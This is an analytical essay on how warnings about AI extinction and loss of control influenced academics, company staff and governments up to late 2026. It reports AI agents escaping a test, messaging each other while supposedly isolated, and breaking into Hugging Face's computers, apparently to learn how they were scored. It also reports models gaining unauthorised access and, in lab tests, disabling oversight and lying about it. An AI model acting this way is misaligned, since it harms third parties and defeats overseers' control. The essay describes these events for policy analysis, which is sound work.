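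Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They say that some experts find it credible that "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity" could follow. Bengio's earlier paper with Hinton and others had used almost the same words as a warning of its own. In the government-backed report the warning became a description of what some experts think, and the next sentences say that others find it implausible. The section gives no probability. It says that a catastrophe would require three things:

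- **Capability:** the system can evade oversight, carry out long plans and stop people from intervening.
- **Propensity:** it tends to use these abilities against people's wishes, because somebody told it to or because its training went wrong.
- **Opportunity:** people have given it enough access and permission to do harm.

This sets out the dispute fairly, because a sceptic can say which of the three is missing. The references are less balanced. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it isn't, and two of those four were not written by sceptics. One is a survey of sceptical arguments co-written by Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent believer in the danger. The other is the paper by Swoboda and colleagues, who found several of the sceptics' arguments weak. One of its authors, Carina Prunkl, was also a lead writer of the report. In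 the remaining two, Jecker and colleagues and Westerstrand and colleagues mostly criticise how people talk about extinction.

A minister who followed these references would learn that critics exist, but would find little of their technical case that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch them in time. The critics are partly to blame, because they seldom publish that case in journals and so leave reviewers little to cite. The panel could still have commissioned a short statement from a leading sceptic.

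The choice of topics probably matters more than the references. The first edition, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second left them out to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, and referred readers to the United Nations panel for the wider effects. Bengio and colleagues explain the change and say it followed extensive consultation. Loss of control takes up only about eight of the 52 pages on risks, and the rest cover topics including fraud, cyberattacks and jobs. But an official who read nothing else might think bias was left out because it had become a minor problem, rather than because the report's scope had changed.

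### The summer of 2026

The review used evidence from before December 2025. Its best examples of AI systems undermining control came from laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the abilities required for a real loss of control, and that agents still failed on longer tasks.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems. Both companies paused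 some of their tests.

After that, advocates could cite an attack on a real company as well as experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. In a passage quoted by Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei cited the attack and warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The incident supports the parts of the extinction argument about unwanted goals and escape from control. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which fits the claim that systems can learn to pursue the reward instead of the task. The incident doesn't support the part about permanent loss, because people discovered and stopped it. Amodei forecast an economic disaster from which people could presumably recover.

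### Company staff become the messengers

No academics or campaigners signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026. Its 1,171 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. The statement warned that companies and countries faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Like the Bletchley declaration, it did not use the word "extinction". Some signatories were blunter in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people had to coordinate "to survive".

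When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, he accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety. According to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), he said Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

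The warning spread further because Anthropic's staff did not deny it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Several academics had been saying the same thing for years, but they could not testify to whether Anthropic had a plan.

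Politicians responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and quoted AI developers' admissions as his reason. Three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate backed the same piece of safety legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Such agreement was unusual, but three senators are far short of the majority needed to pass a law.

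Amodei's requests changed quickly. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that safety advocates, including his own company, had so far asked for modest measures such as transparency laws, limits on chip exports and better data on jobs, because little else had seemed possible. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He said that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. Coxon's posts may also have put pressure on him, but this can't be inferred from the timing alone, since a chief executive is unlikely to develop such a plan in four days.

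In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Rather than adopt Coxon's or Irving's position, he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development.

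### How governments answered

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" and said "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He conceded that there could be some guardrails. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted safety measures but did not want America to lose its lead over China.

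Trump and Johnson gave two different kinds of reason. One is a claim about the risk itself, that the dangers won't happen, and Trump offered no evidence for it. The other is that China would gain from an American slowdown. This could be true even if the danger is real, so someone who accepts the extinction argument still has to answer it.

Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that Trump also called the proposal a conspiracy that helped China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment. Each reading fits a different version of the plan. If only American companies slowed down, China would catch up. If both countries slowed down while America kept restricting chip exports, as Amodei proposed, China would have reason to think that the arrangement was meant to keep it behind. European governments said that halting AI was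 not an option.

The Trump administration nevertheless took some steps toward what Amodei wanted. It agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei says that a document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to the inside evaluators he had proposed. Rivalry with China can therefore lead the two countries to cooperate on preventing accidents, even when it keeps them from agreeing on how fast to develop AI, because neither side wants accidents.

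Many in Washington suspected Amodei's motives. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed warnings like his as overblown or self-serving. After the November essay, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

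Sacks's suspicion was reasonable, because audits and resident evaluators are easier to afford for a company with billions in revenue than for a newcomer, and a general slowdown would suit whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026) made a similar point from the opposite political direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that Anthropic shouldn't set the pace because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. But Karpf concluded that governments should regulate the companies, whereas Sacks used the charge to oppose a proposal to do so. A good test of capture is whether the rules would cost the leading company more than its smaller rivals. Limits on only the most capable models would probably pass this test, but a costly licence for every developer would not.

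The British government was more receptive. On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Like Sunak, Burnham put international leadership ahead of a domestic AI law. Britain has few of the leading AI companies, but it has a respected institute for testing their models, so it has something to gain from hosting international talks on safety.

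### What advocates can take credit for

Advocacy, events, commercial interest and national rivalry all affected what governments did, and each leaves something unexplained.

| Possible cause | What it explains well | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Why the same wording and the same few experts appeared in several capitals | Why governments lost interest in 2025, when funding was high |
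| Events | Why attention rose after ChatGPT and again after the break-ins of 2026 | Why people discussed extinction and not just computer crime |
| Commercial interest | Why executives backed limits that would also bind their rivals | Why OpenAI opposed California's bill, and why a researcher denounced his employer weeks before it was due to sell shares |
| National rivalry | Why Trump refused a slowdown but accepted a hotline | Why anyone proposed a slowdown in the first place |

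Events probably determined when politicians paid attention. They did so in 2023 and 2026, when AI had just surprised them, and much less in 2025. Advocates had more influence over how people interpreted these surprises. Without twenty years of writing about machines that escape control, people might have seen a break-in by software agents as only a serious security failure at OpenAI. Advocates had also helped to staff the institutes and write the proposals that politicians turned to when they wanted to respond.

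The role of commercial interest is the hardest to isolate, because either fear or profit can explain nearly everything the companies asked for. Sacks's charge would be much stronger if internal documents showed executives choosing between safety measures based on how they would affect competitors.

Some of the pressure on politicians in 2026 had little to do with extinction. Axios noted that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. When Barack Obama advised fellow Democrats in September to make AI an election issue, he mentioned safety, protecting children and job losses. Democrats take control of Congress in January. If they pass a strict law, advocates of the extinction argument may take credit that belongs largely to voters with other concerns.

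### Where this left academics

Academics became less prominent as public messengers. In 2023 journalists reported the one-sentence statement as a warning from scientists, with Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list of signatories. Three years later a departing employee and a chief executive set off the debate, and Speaker Johnson responded by calling for "one big meeting" with industry leaders. Professors struggle to compete with people who have used models that the public hasn't seen.

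Academics kept more of their influence over official documents. Bengio chairs the international review, and in October 2024 the European Commission appointed him to chair one of the working groups on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. These roles give academics a say in definitions, evidence and wording, which can last longer than press coverage. But the American government, which has the most power over the leading companies, is not listed among those that nominated the review's panel.

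The division between academics and company staff is also less clear than it looks. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song, who signed the July statement as vice presidents of Google and Meta, built their reputations as professors at Berkeley, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI built his at Harvard. Computer scientists can gain influence by moving to a company, but they then work for an employer with a stake in the outcome of the debate.

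Scholars who study law, politics or the social effects of technology rarely have that option. The rise of company insiders has therefore strengthened Amba Kak's 2023 complaint about who counts as an expert. Insiders can report what a model did and what their employer has failed to prepare for. But by the end of 2026, governments also needed to know whether a treaty with China would hold and who would bear the cost of a slowdown.
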